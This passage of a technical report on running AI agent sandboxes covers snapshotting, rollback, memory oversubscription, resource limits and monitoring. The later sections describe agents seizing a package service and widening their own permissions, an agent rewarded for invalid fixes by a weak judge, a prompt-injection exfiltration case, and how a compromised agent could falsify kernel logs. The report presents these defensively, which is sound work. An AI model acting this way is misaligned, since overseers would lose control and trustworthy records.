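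A mismatch between an agent's files and its conversation history can be dangerous. Suppose an agent removes malicious code from a project, scans the result and notes that it is clean. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the conversation, the agent may rely on its earlier note and release the infected version.

*TenonAgent* (2026) sets out the conditions under which saving only the files is enough. The conversation must be stored outside the sandbox, and each command must run as a new process that needs nothing left in memory by an earlier one. All the files that later commands need must be in folders that the operator keeps. The last command and every process it started must have finished. Many coding agents already come close to meeting these conditions. The shop's agent does not while the shop's services are running, unless a script can restart them.

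### How pausing, saving and copying work

Pausing a sandbox stops all its processes but leaves their memory in place. This frees the processor for other work and lets the sandbox resume almost at once. However, the memory stays occupied, and a machine failure would still destroy the session.

Saving to disk lets the operator free the memory too. The steps are similar in most systems:

1. The platform waits for the current command to finish and holds back new ones.
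2. It freezes every process in the sandbox, so that nothing changes during the save.
3. It writes the memory to disk. For a virtual machine, the hypervisor does this. For ordinary Linux processes and containers, a tool called CRIU can do it, and *Seamless Transitions* (2025), a review of ways to move running programs between machines, explains that later saves need to include only what has changed.
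4. It saves the files as they were at the same moment.
5. It marks the save as complete only if every part succeeded, then unfreezes the sandbox or shuts it down.

The files and memory have to match because each depends on the other. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a rollback restores only the files, a running program's memory still holds file contents that no longer exist.

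To resume an environment, the platform restores its files and processes before accepting new commands. Most of the memory can be loaded later, as with a start-up snapshot. TimeTravelContainer, the gVisor-based tool introduced earlier, fetches memory when a program needs it and loads the rest in the background.

Copy-on-write lets a platform copy a running sandbox faster than saving it and loading it twice, and without doubling the memory. The original and the copy share the same pages of memory, which the platform marks read-only. When a program in either sandbox tries to change a page, the processor interrupts it, and the platform makes a private copy of that page, usually 4 kilobytes, before the program continues. If a sandbox uses 5 GB and its copy changes 200 MB, the copy needs about 200 MB of extra memory.

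The copies also share each file until one of them edits it. Some file systems then duplicate only the changed blocks, while simpler ones duplicate the whole file.

Dong and colleagues found that each step of a coding agent changed, on average, 12.2% of the agent process's memory and about 0.005% of its file data. Copies become less alike as they work, so the memory savings shrink. Copies made this way also need new random seeds, as do sandboxes restored from a start-up snapshot.

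### Cognition's whole-machine snapshots

Cognition saves the state of Devin's microVMs during long waits. It argues that a container would have to keep running through such waits. The operator then pays for the idle time and loses the session if the container crashes, reaches a time limit or has to move to another machine.

A microVM's hypervisor saves the memory, processes and files, so the machine can shut down until a test result or review comment arrives. Hypervisors suit this task because they can save a virtual machine's memory as one block, without handling each program separately. The drawback is that they also save the guest's kernel and other data the agent may not need.

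Cognition's argument holds for a plain container whose work depends on running programs, because Docker can turn the container's files into a new image, but that image doesn't include what was in memory. The argument doesn't hold for all containers, because an operator can keep a container's files on separate storage, and CRIU has been able to save running containers for years.

Cognition's stronger argument is about reliability. Making snapshots work across thousands of sessions, each with its own code and packages, took the company longer than any other part of its infrastructure. Cognition's account doesn't include resume times or failure rates, so a buyer would need to ask for both.

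### TimeTravelContainer: copying chip-design sessions

Guo and colleagues at NVIDIA tested TimeTravelContainer with tools that agents use to design computer chips. These tools are hard to copy because they can take minutes or hours to load a design and hold many gigabytes in memory. Engineers often run them on shared machines where they lack administrator rights.

In the first test, the team copied sessions of Innovus, a commercial program that an agent uses to position large blocks on a chip. The usual method is to save the design, start a second copy of Innovus and load the design there. For the smaller of two designs, this took 86.5 seconds, including 75.1 seconds for loading. TimeTravelContainer made a usable copy in 1.03 seconds. For the larger design, the time fell from 185.7 to 3.01 seconds.

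Memory use depended on how much the copies had changed. Six sessions of the larger design needed 50.1 GB with the usual method and 14.0 GB with TimeTravelContainer, a saving of 72%. After each session had made and checked several edits, the saving was 34%. The paper's summary gives a range of 31–72%, but its detailed results include a saving of 24% for two sessions of the larger design.

In the second test, an agent's tools repaired violations of manufacturing rules, using the program KLayout to check each attempt. The usual method restarts KLayout for each attempt, while TimeTravelContainer starts it once and copies the prepared session. Over ten attempts, TimeTravelContainer was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the usual method on seven small designs and 8.0 to 9.7 times as fast on three larger ones (the summary gives the maximum as 9.4). The longest job fell from 23.7 hours to 2.5 hours, most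 of which was spent preparing the first session.

These tests replayed fixed sequences of tool commands and left out the time a model spends thinking, so a complete agent would gain less. In the Innovus workflow, faster copying would barely change the total time, because connecting the parts of the chip takes minutes per attempt. The comparison also covered only the tools' usual methods, not other fast copying systems. The results are good evidence for programs that load slowly and then change little of their memory, but weaker evidence for the shop's agent, whose services start quickly.

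### Other ways to copy an environment

DeltaBox is built for search, in which an agent tries one step, goes back and tries another, often dozens of times. After each step, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and starts a new layer for file changes. To go back, it copies the frozen process and switches to the matching layer of files. Going back took an average of 1.86 milliseconds, compared with 425 milliseconds for the DeltaBox team's own installation of E2B, which restores a whole virtual machine. DeltaBox does most of the saving while the agent waits for the model's response. In replays of 12 coding searches, saving and restoring took about 42% of the total time with E2B and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

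DeltaBox is fast, but it does not roll back files outside the task's repository, so changes elsewhere on the disk remain. All the copies also run in one virtual machine and share its kernel. This is reasonable for several attempts at one task, but different customers would need separate virtual machines.

*TClone* (Huang, Asch et al., 2026) copies whole desktops for agents that click and type in ordinary applications. Each copy has its own windows, clipboard and browser. Making 16 copies took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 using standard CRIU. TClone also limits what a copy can access, since a copied desktop would otherwise contain all the user's saved logins. It records which files and system calls an application needs when a person uses it, then blocks the rest for the agent.

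*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a simpler approach, BranchFS, which copies only files. An agent can test several fixes in separate branches. The first successful branch updates the original files and the others become invalid, so there are no conflicting edits to merge. Creating a branch takes less than 0.35 milliseconds. Wang and Zheng also propose a Linux system call that would manage processes and memory in the same way, but have not built it.

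| System | What it copies | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| TimeTravelContainer | A whole container, including memory and internal connections | An ordinary user account |
| DeltaBox | The agent's processes and the task's repository | A kernel module inside the virtual machine |
| TClone | A whole desktop, including memory and windows | A kernel module and a modified version of CRIU |
| BranchFS | Files | An ordinary user account |

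The teams used different workloads, so their timings do not show which system is fastest. Copying files is enough for most coding agents, and Wang and Zheng note that current agents mainly save files. TimeTravelContainer is better for a program that loads slowly and runs on a machine the team doesn't control. DeltaBox suits a laboratory that rolls back environments thousands of times a day and can change its own virtual machines. A kernel module is a poor choice for a small team, because an error in it can affect everything running on that kernel.

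### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring a sandbox does not undo emails, payments or changes to databases outside it. PocketOS, for example, could not have recovered its database by restoring the agent's sandbox, because the database was on Railway's servers.

Rolling back an agent can make it repeat an action outside the environment, such as a payment. An ordinary program would retry a payment with the same reference number, so the service could recognize the repeat, but a restored agent may write a new request with a new number. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials in which it was restored to a point before the payment, and never paid twice without a restore.

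Changing the order of acting and recording does not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues interrupted an agent during 96 payments, messages and other outside actions, when it had either acted or recorded the action but not yet done both. After recovery, the agent usually repeated the action if it had acted first, and usually skipped it if it had recorded it first, even though the action had never happened. One of these two errors occurred in more than 90% of cases.

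A safer method is for the harness to create the reference number and store it outside the sandbox before the agent acts. After a restore, the harness can check with the service whether the request went through and, if it did not, retry with the same number. If the service doesn't support such checks, a person should decide whether to retry.

Some changes outside the sandbox can be reversed. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that records the original values before an agent changes a database. To roll back, the system restores those values in reverse order and then restores the sandbox. It keeps the agent's conversation and adds a note about the restored state and the previous attempt, so that the agent doesn't rely on work that no longer exists or repeat a failed attempt. In tests on system and database administration, this added only 1–3% to the completion time.

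However, the prototype can reverse only the database commands it supports, and it rejects others. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a customer updated an order after the agent did, restoring the old value could erase the customer's change.

Connections and credentials can also fail when an environment resumes. Servers often close connections during a long wait, and TClone closes all outside connections when it makes a copy. Programs in the sandbox need to reconnect, and the harness should replace expired tokens with new short-lived ones.

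The opposite problem is that a used approval can become available again. Zheng and colleagues found that a restored agent could reuse a single-use approval if the service checked only that it was genuine. The reuse failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals, so the agent must not be able to roll back that list.

A snapshot taken in the middle of a task, unlike one taken at start-up, usually contains any customer records and other private data the agent has read. The operator should therefore encrypt mid-task snapshots, restrict who can open them and set a date for deleting them. According to Wu and colleagues, E2B keeps snapshots until someone deletes them.

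A save can also preserve an attacker's changes. If the agent installed a malicious package before the save, every restore brings it back. After a suspected attack, the operator should build a new sandbox from the original disk image and copy over only the changes that someone has checked.

### Choosing when to save

Saving after every command is unnecessary for most work. An operator can use these rules:

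1. Save after slow preparation, before a risky change such as a package upgrade, and before a long wait.
2. Save between commands, never during one.
3. Save only files if a script can rebuild everything else in an acceptable time. Otherwise, save memory and processes too.
4. Before an outside action, store its reference number outside the sandbox. Do not automatically restore an earlier save without checking what happened to that action.
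5. During a wait of a few seconds, leave the sandbox running or pause it. During a wait of hours, save it and shut it down.
6. Test a resume after a realistic wait. The services should reconnect, old tokens should fail and the next test should pass.

The shop's two-hour wait illustrates how the costs and delays compare. Suppose the sandbox costs 10 cents an hour to run, and storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month. The sandbox has 4 GB of memory in use and 6 GB of changed files. Saving the memory takes about 16 seconds, based on E2B's figure of about 4 seconds per gigabyte, cited by Dong and colleagues. Assume resuming takes 10 seconds and restarting the services from saved files takes 90.

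| Choice | Machine time | Storage | Total cost | Delay when the review arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sandbox running | 20 cents | None extra | 20 cents | None |
| Save files and memory | 0.07 cents | 0.27 cents | About 0.3 cents | 10 seconds |
| Save files only | 0.25 cents | 0.16 cents | About 0.4 cents | 90 seconds |

With 1,000 such waits a day, keeping the sandboxes running would cost $200, while either kind of save would cost about $4 or less. At these prices, a full save is cheaper than keeping a sandbox running if the wait lasts longer than about half a minute.

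Failed resumes lengthen the wait needed for saving to pay off. If one resume in 100 fails and repeating the lost work costs $5, each save costs an extra 5 cents on average, so saving pays off only for waits longer than about half an hour. If 4% of resumes fail, saving for a two-hour wait costs about as much as leaving the sandbox running. Saving a sandbox also does little to cut costs for an operator that owns its machines, unless other work can use the freed memory.

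Saving only the files is the best choice for the shop. It costs almost the same as a full save, works with an ordinary container and keeps the contents of memory off the disk. It adds 90 seconds, but that will hardly matter when the reviewer has already taken two hours.

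## Running many environments on few machines

Shutting down a sandbox during a long wait frees its machine for hours. A sandbox also sits almost idle after every step, while the model writes the agent's next tool call. An operator can use that spare capacity through oversubscription, which means allocating sandboxes more total processor time or memory than the machine has. This saves more when sandboxes usually need little, but it becomes riskier the more often they need a lot at the same time.

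### What a coding agent uses

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) reports second-by-second measurements of Claude Code repairing real software projects with two different models. Each task ran in its own container, with no resource limits, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory.

Early in a task, memory use averaged about 185 MB, most of it for the harness, which ran inside the container. When the agent ran tests or installed packages, memory use rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for one or two seconds. In the most extreme task, the peak was 4,060 MB and the average was 264 MB.

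| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 33 | 111 |
| Average length of a task | 5.8 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Average processor use | 13.2% of one core | 7.6% of one core |
| Time spent in tool calls | 28.5% | 35.8% |
| Memory bursts (over 300 MB) that fell in tool calls | 98.5% | 67.3% |
| Tasks in which the agent ran the same test three or more times in a row | 85% | 97% |

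Almost every burst with Haiku occurred during a tool call, so an operator could tell from the timing of those calls when bursts were possible. With GLM, a third of the bursts occurred outside tool calls, and a scheduler that monitored only those calls would miss them.

The size of a burst is harder to predict than its timing because it depends on the command. Git operations needed about 14 MB on average, while test runs often needed hundreds of MB. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions, so measurements from earlier runs do not reliably predict later ones.

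These figures come from one harness and one set of tasks, and agents doing other work can need far less. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with mathematics, science and document tasks, a container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 containers needed only about 100 GB. Operators should measure what their own agents use before buying machines.

### How much memory 64 agents need

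A machine running many coding agents usually runs out of memory before processor time. At Haiku's average processor use, 64 agents would keep about eight of the 24 cores busy. The amount of memory reserved for them depends on how cautious the operator is.

Reserving 2 GB for each of the 64 agents takes 128 GB, which is all of the machine's memory. Reserving only the baseline of 0.185 GB for each takes about 12 GB, but that would run out as soon as a few agents started their tests.

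A figure in between comes from assuming that each agent uses 2 GB throughout every tool call and 185 MB the rest of the time. Haiku spent 28.5% of its time in tool calls, so on average 64 × 0.285 = 18.2 agents would be in one. If the calls fall independently, the standard deviation is √(64 × 0.285 × 0.715) = 3.6. Allowing three standard deviations above the average covers 29 agents at once:

`12 GB + 29 × (2 − 0.185) GB ≈ 65 GB`

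This is half the full reservation, and demand would exceed it about 0.14% of the time, or 40 seconds in an eight-hour day. With GLM's 35.8%, the same calculation gives about 74 GB, which still excludes the bursts between tool calls.

The weak assumption is that environments' demands for resources are independent. A laboratory starts a batch of tasks at the same moment, so their installations coincide. Memory use also tends to peak about two thirds of the way through a task, so tasks that start together are likely to peak at similar times. When a model service recovers from a slow period, it may return many tool calls at once.

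Suppose the 64 agents are in eight groups of eight, and all the agents in a group make their tool calls at the same time. The average is still 18.2, but the standard deviation rises from 3.6 to 10.2, and the same safety margin now requires about 101 GB. If all 64 make their calls at the same time, they need the full 128 GB, and a machine with 65 GB fails at the first test run. An operator can reduce this risk by starting tasks a few seconds apart, spreading each batch over many machines and mixing unrelated work on each machine.

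### When memory runs out

When memory runs out, the Linux kernel kills a process to free some. According to Zheng and colleagues, this is worse for an agent than for most cloud software because restarting is slow and the second attempt may follow a different path. In their tests, preparing the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total task time. Keeping the harness outside the sandbox, as recommended earlier, protects the conversation, but the harness then uses memory on another machine.

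Container software has separate settings for the amount of memory it guarantees and the hard limit above which the kernel kills a process. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when the company set both to the same value, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents' command-line skills. Tripling the limit reduced the rate to 2.1%, and removing the limit reduced it to 0.5%.

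The model's score also changed with the resource limits. With up to three times the specified resources, the differences in score were within the noise, probably because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. With more than that, agents began to succeed with heavier methods, such as installing large packages, and with no limit the score was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest setting. Anthropic therefore advises evaluators to publish both settings and to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

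A single memory limit per sandbox still suits a coding agent poorly. A limit set at peak usage leaves over 90% of the memory unused, while one set near the average kills ordinary test runs. Each test run can also leave some memory occupied, up to 502 MB, so a limit that was high enough for the first run may be too low for the fifth.

AgentCgroup, the system that Zheng and colleagues built in response, puts each shell command in its own control group. An agent can state in advance whether a command will need much memory. If memory runs short, the system slows down low-priority commands, then freezes them, and kills them only as a last resort. It then adds a message to the command's output suggesting a smaller job. In a replay of three recorded tasks that needed 1,233 MB on a machine limited to 1,100 MB, ordinary Linux killed one. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority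 task took only 2.8% longer. The test was very small, and the prototype needs a modified kernel.

*TenonAgent* removes sandboxes from memory between steps and controls how fast running ones grow. It completed every task in its tests with memory oversubscribed by up to 8.6 times. Without the growth control, a run with 8 GB had three out-of-memory failures and took 44% longer. Removing idle sandboxes is not enough by itself because the active ones can still fill memory.

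### From tasks per day to sandboxes

The average number of sandboxes running at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one lasts. If a company starts 10,000 tasks a day and each takes half an hour:

`10,000 × 0.5 hours ÷ 24 hours ≈ 208 sandboxes`

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If all the tasks arrive during an eight-hour working day, the average over those hours is 625. If each sandbox keeps running for two hours while a reviewer looks at the change, it lasts 2.5 hours, and the round-the-clock average rises from 208 to 1,042. Shutting down sandboxes during reviews can therefore save more than any improvement in packing.

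The average number of sandboxes running at once is a poor guide to the peak. One part of DeepSeek's platform creates about 3 million sandboxes a day, half of which last less than about 17 minutes. If they all lasted 17 minutes and arrived evenly, about 35,000 would run at once, but the reported peak is about 380,000. Some of the difference comes from a minority of sandboxes that run for hours, but bursts must account for much of the rest, since a single job can request 32,000 sandboxes.

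### How DeepSeek packs its machines

The September 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues on DeepSeek's platform, DSec, gives the most detailed public account of oversubscription for agents. One of DeepSeek's clusters has nearly 160 machines, with 30,000 cores and about 250 TB of memory in total. At its peak, the cluster had 380,000 sandboxes, or about 2,400 per machine and 13 per core, with about 0.66 GB of memory for each sandbox.

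The paper's example request is for four cores and 4 GB of memory. If every sandbox at the peak had requested that much, the total would have been about six times the cluster's memory and 50 times its cores. Overcommitting like this is workable because around 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor time they request.

DeepSeek uses several schedulers that do not coordinate, because a scheduler that kept an exact, shared count of free capacity would struggle to place 5,000 new sandboxes a second. Each scheduler uses load measurements that may be slightly out of date and adjusts them for the sandboxes it has just placed. To prevent overload, the chosen machine checks its own current load and refuses the sandbox if it has no room. The scheduler then tries another machine. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls this scheduling with relaxed consistency.

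When DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80% busy, the schedulers send some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines. In one cluster, 200 rented machines take about 30% of the overflow at peak times. Only tasks whose files DeepSeek has already copied to the cloud can run there.

#### Saving memory

MicroVMs waste memory in two ways. The host and each microVM may keep separate copies of the same file data, and a microVM does not automatically return memory it has finished with. DeepSeek lets microVMs on one machine share a single copy of read-only files, which cut peak memory use by 40% in a test with real training work. A second feature returns memory to the host when it holds file data that a microVM has not used for a while. This barely changed the peak but reduced memory use over the whole run by 21%. Memory use was lowest with both features on. Sharing the files raised peak processor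 load from 26.5% to 41.4%, so it suits machines with processor time to spare.

DeepSeek also confines each group of containers to one section of a machine's processors and the memory closest to them. This let a machine run more than 2,500 containers before their work noticeably slowed, up from about 1,000.

#### Protecting urgent work

DeepSeek sorts sandboxes into two classes. Latency-sensitive ones, such as an agent playing a game with a time limit per move, run first, and best-effort ones use whatever processor time is left. Priority alone helped very little, because a modern core can run two programs at once, and a low-priority program on one half slows the one on the other half. DeepSeek also stops the two classes from sharing a core at the same time.

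In a test with a chess program, background work that filled half the machine slowed each move by 45% without these controls. Priority alone improved this by at most 3.4%, while both controls together limited the slowdown to 17%. DeepSeek considers that tolerable, and it probably is for a game, but it would be too much for an agent testing whether a change made a program 10% faster.

### When sharing a machine changes the result

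An agent that measures speed can get wrong measurements on a crowded machine. If it rewrites a function and times the new version while another sandbox is compiling a large project, the new version may look slow and the agent may discard a good change. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines tool-call fidelity as the property that a tool call takes the same time and returns the same result as it would on a machine with all its promised resources free.

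Their system, published in November 2026, schedules individual tool calls as well as whole sandboxes. It exploits the fact that an agent cannot tell a delayed tool call from a slow model, whereas a tool call that starts on time and runs slowly gives a misleading measurement. All the agent's requests to the model go through a proxy on the host, and the process works like this:

1. The model's response arrives at the proxy. If it asks only to read or edit files, the proxy passes it on at once.
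2. If it contains a shell command, TideSand predicts how many cores the command will need from the highest use in that sandbox's last three heavy calls. If the prediction is at least half the sandbox's limit, TideSand sets aside the full limit.
3. The proxy releases the response if the cores in use, plus those set aside, stay within 70% of the machine. Traffic between the processor and memory has a similar limit.
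4. Otherwise the response waits. A smaller call behind it may go first if it fits.

On a 64-core machine, for example, the limit is about 45 cores. If 30 are busy and a sandbox capped at eight cores recently used five, TideSand sets aside eight and releases the call, which brings the total to 38. A second call of the same size would bring the total to 46, so that call waits.

When memory is more than 90% full, TideSand moves most of the memory of sandboxes that are waiting for the model to disk, and loads it back before releasing their next tool call. If the machine still becomes overloaded, TideSand stops some of the calls it has prepared for rollback, restores their sandboxes to an earlier save and reruns the calls later. It rolled back fewer than 0.5% of calls in the tests. As with any rollback, an operator would have to exclude calls that act on outside services.

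Li and colleagues replayed recorded work by two models on three sets of demanding tasks. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, which gives every sandbox its full allocation throughout. The gain varied partly because processor use rises and falls more sharply in some tasks than in others.

But strict reservation is the most wasteful alternative. Simple oversubscription, which admits sandboxes whenever the machine appears to have room, sometimes completed more calls than TideSand but distorted many more of them. The clearest evidence comes from AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster. The team rescored the same finished programs under each policy.

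| Policy | Average change in score, compared with a run under strict reservation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reservation, run again | +1% | 5% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |
| Simple oversubscription | +77% | 278% |

Because the programs were identical, every change in score came from the machines. The replays also kept the agents' decisions fixed, but in live work a false measurement could lead an agent to choose a worse approach, so the harm could be larger.

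The team also tested its own version of AgentCgroup's controls. With these controls, between 52% and 84% of the longer tool calls ran within 10% of their reference time, well below TideSand's share. The comparison is not entirely fair, because this version could not give each command its own control group. Still, slowing a command to save memory conflicts with keeping its running time close to the reference.

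Most coding work doesn't need this precision. The shop's agent needs only the pass or fail result of the date test, which is the same whether the test takes three seconds or four, unless it has a time limit. A small operator can get most of the benefit by running timed tests on reserved machines and oversubscribing the others.

### Sandboxes as a share of the bill

Li and colleagues calculated how much of the cost of running an agent goes to the sandbox's processor and memory. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, excluding tasks that need a GPU and with each model set to its maximum effort, the share was 16.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% for GPT-6 Luna. Luna's share is higher than GPT-6 Sol's because its text costs about a twentieth as much, which makes the total much smaller. Halving the cost of sandboxes would cut the total by 8% with GPT-6 Sol and 37% with Luna.

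The share has probably been rising. Among models released in November 2025, the cheapest one able to pass half of an older version of the benchmark cost $4.50 per million tokens (pieces of text). By July 2026, a newly released model could do this for 11 cents per million tokens. The price of renting processors and memory stayed about the same.

Whether oversubscription saves money also depends on how often it kills tasks. At the earlier price of 10 cents an hour, sandboxes for 10,000 half-hour tasks a day cost $500. Fitting twice as many on each machine would save $250 a day. If a killed task wastes $2 of model use, 125 extra failures a day, or 1.25% of the tasks, would cancel the saving. With a cheap model that wastes only 10 cents per failure, the break-even rate, in money alone, would be 25%.

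A customer who rents sandboxes gets this saving only if the price reflects actual use. Some products disclose their terms. Modal, for example, distinguishes guaranteed processor time from the higher amount a sandbox may use when the machine has spare capacity. E2B assigns physical memory only when a program first accesses it. Buyers should ask which resources their provider guarantees, especially if they run evaluations.

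### Limits for tenants and runaway programs

A customer can start a thousand sandboxes without breaking the limits on any one of them, so DeepSeek sets quotas on projects. People and agents with permission can create smaller projects inside their own and give them part of the quota. Together, these smaller projects can never exceed the parent's limits, so an agent cannot gain capacity by creating other agents.

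Runaway programs can exhaust resources that operators forget to limit. One of DeepSeek's agents ran a command that prints the same line forever. The platform recorded all output so that users could fetch it later, and it stored tens of gigabytes from this command. The cap on text returned to a model, described earlier, would not have helped because the full output reaches the disk first.

For the shop, a reasonable set of limits might be:

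| Resource | Limit on each sandbox | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 GB guaranteed, 3 GB at most | Leaves room for short bursts |
| Processor | Two cores, more if idle | One compilation should not slow every test |
| Processes | 500 | A faulty script can start copies of itself without end |
| Stored output | 20 MB per command | Endless printing fills the disk |
| Disk | 10 GB of new files | Downloads and build files accumulate |
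| Time | Ten minutes per command, two hours per task | Some programs never finish |

The shop also needs to limit how many sandboxes run at once and how fast new ones start, say 20 running and five new ones a minute, so that a flood of public issues cannot use up its budget. These numbers are starting points. A limit that stops ordinary work more than occasionally is too low. When an agent reaches a limit, the harness should report which one so that the agent can try a smaller command.

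Resource limits cannot prevent every failure. Another DeepSeek agent searched the whole file tree for a piece of text, and reading one of the kernel's own status files triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. On a server where thousands of containers share one kernel, such a crash would stop them all. DeepSeek runs its containers inside several virtual machines per server, so a kernel crash stops only the containers in one virtual machine.

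### The security cost of dense sharing

The more sandboxes a machine holds, the more an escape from one of them exposes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and keep different users' work separate, even though each machine then fits fewer sandboxes.

Several ways of saving memory and processor time also weaken the separation between sandboxes:

- When microVMs share one copy of a file, a program may be able to work out from small differences in speed whether another sandbox has recently read it. Sharing is safest for standard tools that everyone has, and worst for a customer's own files.
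- When two sandboxes share a processor core, they may be able to signal to each other or leak secrets, as in OpenAI's test of agents in separate microVMs. DeepSeek's rule against sharing cores separates urgent work from background work, so two users in the same class can still share one. For security, the rule has to separate customers.
- Idle memory moved to disk can contain secrets, so it needs the same encryption and deletion as a snapshot.
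- A proxy like TideSand's handles every conversation between the agents on a machine and their models. It needs the same protection as the harness.

DeepSeek's sandboxes all belong to one company, which can tolerate a leak between two training tasks more easily than a cloud provider can tolerate one between two customers. Its figure of 2,500 containers per machine is therefore a poor target for a public service. A provider with many customers can still oversubscribe processor time on machines dedicated to a single customer. The more sensitive the data, the less the provider should share memory or cores between customers.

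### Replacing execution with a simulator

A laboratory could avoid much of this cost by predicting the results of code instead of running it. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do this. The agent still reads and edits real files in a very light sandbox. When it tries to run a program or a test, one model predicts the output, and when it submits its fix, a second model predicts whether the project's tests would pass. The laboratory doesn't need a disk image for each project, so it can also train on projects that are too hard to install. Because the code never runs, it also cannot escape the sandbox or use up memory.

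The predictions are often wrong. An agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.1 fixed 68.4% of a standard set of bugs with real output and 60.2% with output from the best simulator. Both figures come from running real tests. The second model predicted the final test result correctly 77% of the time, and about 22% of the fixes it accepted were wrong.

Simulated output did less harm when the team used it to produce training examples. A model trained on 5,700 examples from the simulator fixed 52.2% of the bugs, compared with 51.4% for one trained on the same number of examples from real containers. Reinforcement learning was riskier. When the team used a weaker version of the model that judges fixes, the agent learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the judge accepted. A stronger judge prevented this in the team's main run, but an agent can exploit the errors of any judge that makes them.

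The simulator runs a large model for every test command, which takes GPUs, so it replaces one hardware requirement with another. It also can't reliably measure a program's speed. Its most important limitation is that both models receive the correct fix as a reference, hidden from the agent. That fix exists only for bugs someone has already solved. Nobody has solved the shop's delivery-date bug yet, so the shop's agent has to actually run the tests.

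## Monitoring, stopping and testing the environment

The shop's agent can work for two hours without anyone watching. If something goes wrong in that time, the shop has to notice it, stop the agent and find out what it did. All of this depends on records that the agent cannot change.

### What to record, and where

The harness's log of tool calls is the easiest record to keep, but it omits much of what happens in the sandbox. When the agent runs `pytest`, the harness records one command, even though the tests may start a dozen other programs. NVIDIA points out that an application has no visibility into another program after handing control to it. The kernel still handles everything that program does, so a kernel-level monitor can record it.

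| Event | What records it | Details to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Harness | The full command, its result and the model version |
| Programs started | A monitor at kernel level | The program, its arguments and whatever started it |
| Network connections | Gateway | Destination, account used, amount of data, allowed or refused |
| Credential use | Credential broker | The action, the agent's identity and the person who started the task |
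| Changes to limits | Scheduler and cloud account | Old and new settings, and who changed them |

Every entry from a run needs the same run number, so that someone can follow one agent through all five logs. Changes to limits matter because an agent that widens its own permissions can make its later actions look authorized. When OpenAI investigated its package service in early July, it found an unknown user account, unfamiliar add-ons and altered settings, which showed that agents had taken control of the service.

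In a microVM, the record of which programs ran has to come from the guest's own kernel, and an agent that took over that kernel could falsify the record. The gateway's record would still be accurate, which is a good reason to keep both.

Each component should immediately send its log entries to storage that accepts new records but no edits or deletions. Neither the agents nor the services they use should have a login for that storage. The system should also raise an alert if a running sandbox stops sending records. Anthropic found one of its security incidents seven months after it happened, so deleting logs after 30 days is too soon. Logs can contain customers' data and stray passwords, so they need the same protection as snapshots.

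Even a complete log can make an attack look harmless. Anthropic warns that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. In the Cowork attack described earlier, the destination was Anthropic's own API, so a list of destinations would have shown nothing unusual, but a record of which account received the upload could have revealed the problem. Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

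Decoys can reveal problems that ordinary logs do not. An operator can store a fake credential that no legitimate task needs and raise an alert if anything uses it. OpenAI is adding such tripwires to its research systems.

### What isolation hides from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors programs, files and connections for signs of an attack and can usually stop a suspicious program. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked why their EDR could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine that confines the agent also keeps out monitoring software on the host. Cowork appears in the EDR as a single hypervisor process, whose contents the EDR cannot read.

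Anthropic now lets administrators export Cowork's event logs in a standard format, so a company can reconstruct an agent's actions or answer an auditor. Anthropic acknowledges that retrieving logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. The logs can't be used to stop a program before it does damage, and they contain only the events Cowork was built to record.

A company can partly make up for this by watching traffic where it leaves the virtual machine. If it builds its own sandboxes, it can also put a monitor in the disk image, though an agent with administrator rights could switch that monitor off. If a company's rules require live monitoring of every machine that handles its data, running the agents on its own servers may be simpler than making an exception for each laptop. Anthropic advises builders to raise the subject early.

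### Stopping an agent

A developer at a laptop can interrupt the agent. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem, which gets harder as commands become longer and people run several agents at once. An unattended agent needs a stop control that does not depend on someone watching the screen.

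Deleting the sandbox is a poor first step because it destroys the evidence and can leave the agent's credentials valid. A better order is:

1. Refuse the agent's requests to the model, so that it cannot choose new actions.
2. Close the sandbox's connections at the gateway.
3. Revoke the session's tokens.
4. Freeze the sandbox and save its files and memory where no agent can read them.
5. Cancel queued tasks and scheduled restarts, and stop any copies of the sandbox.
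6. Check outside services for unfinished actions, then delete the sandbox.

Software can begin the first four steps without waiting for a person.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that handles the first step for the company's research. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's number. When that job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are cached, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

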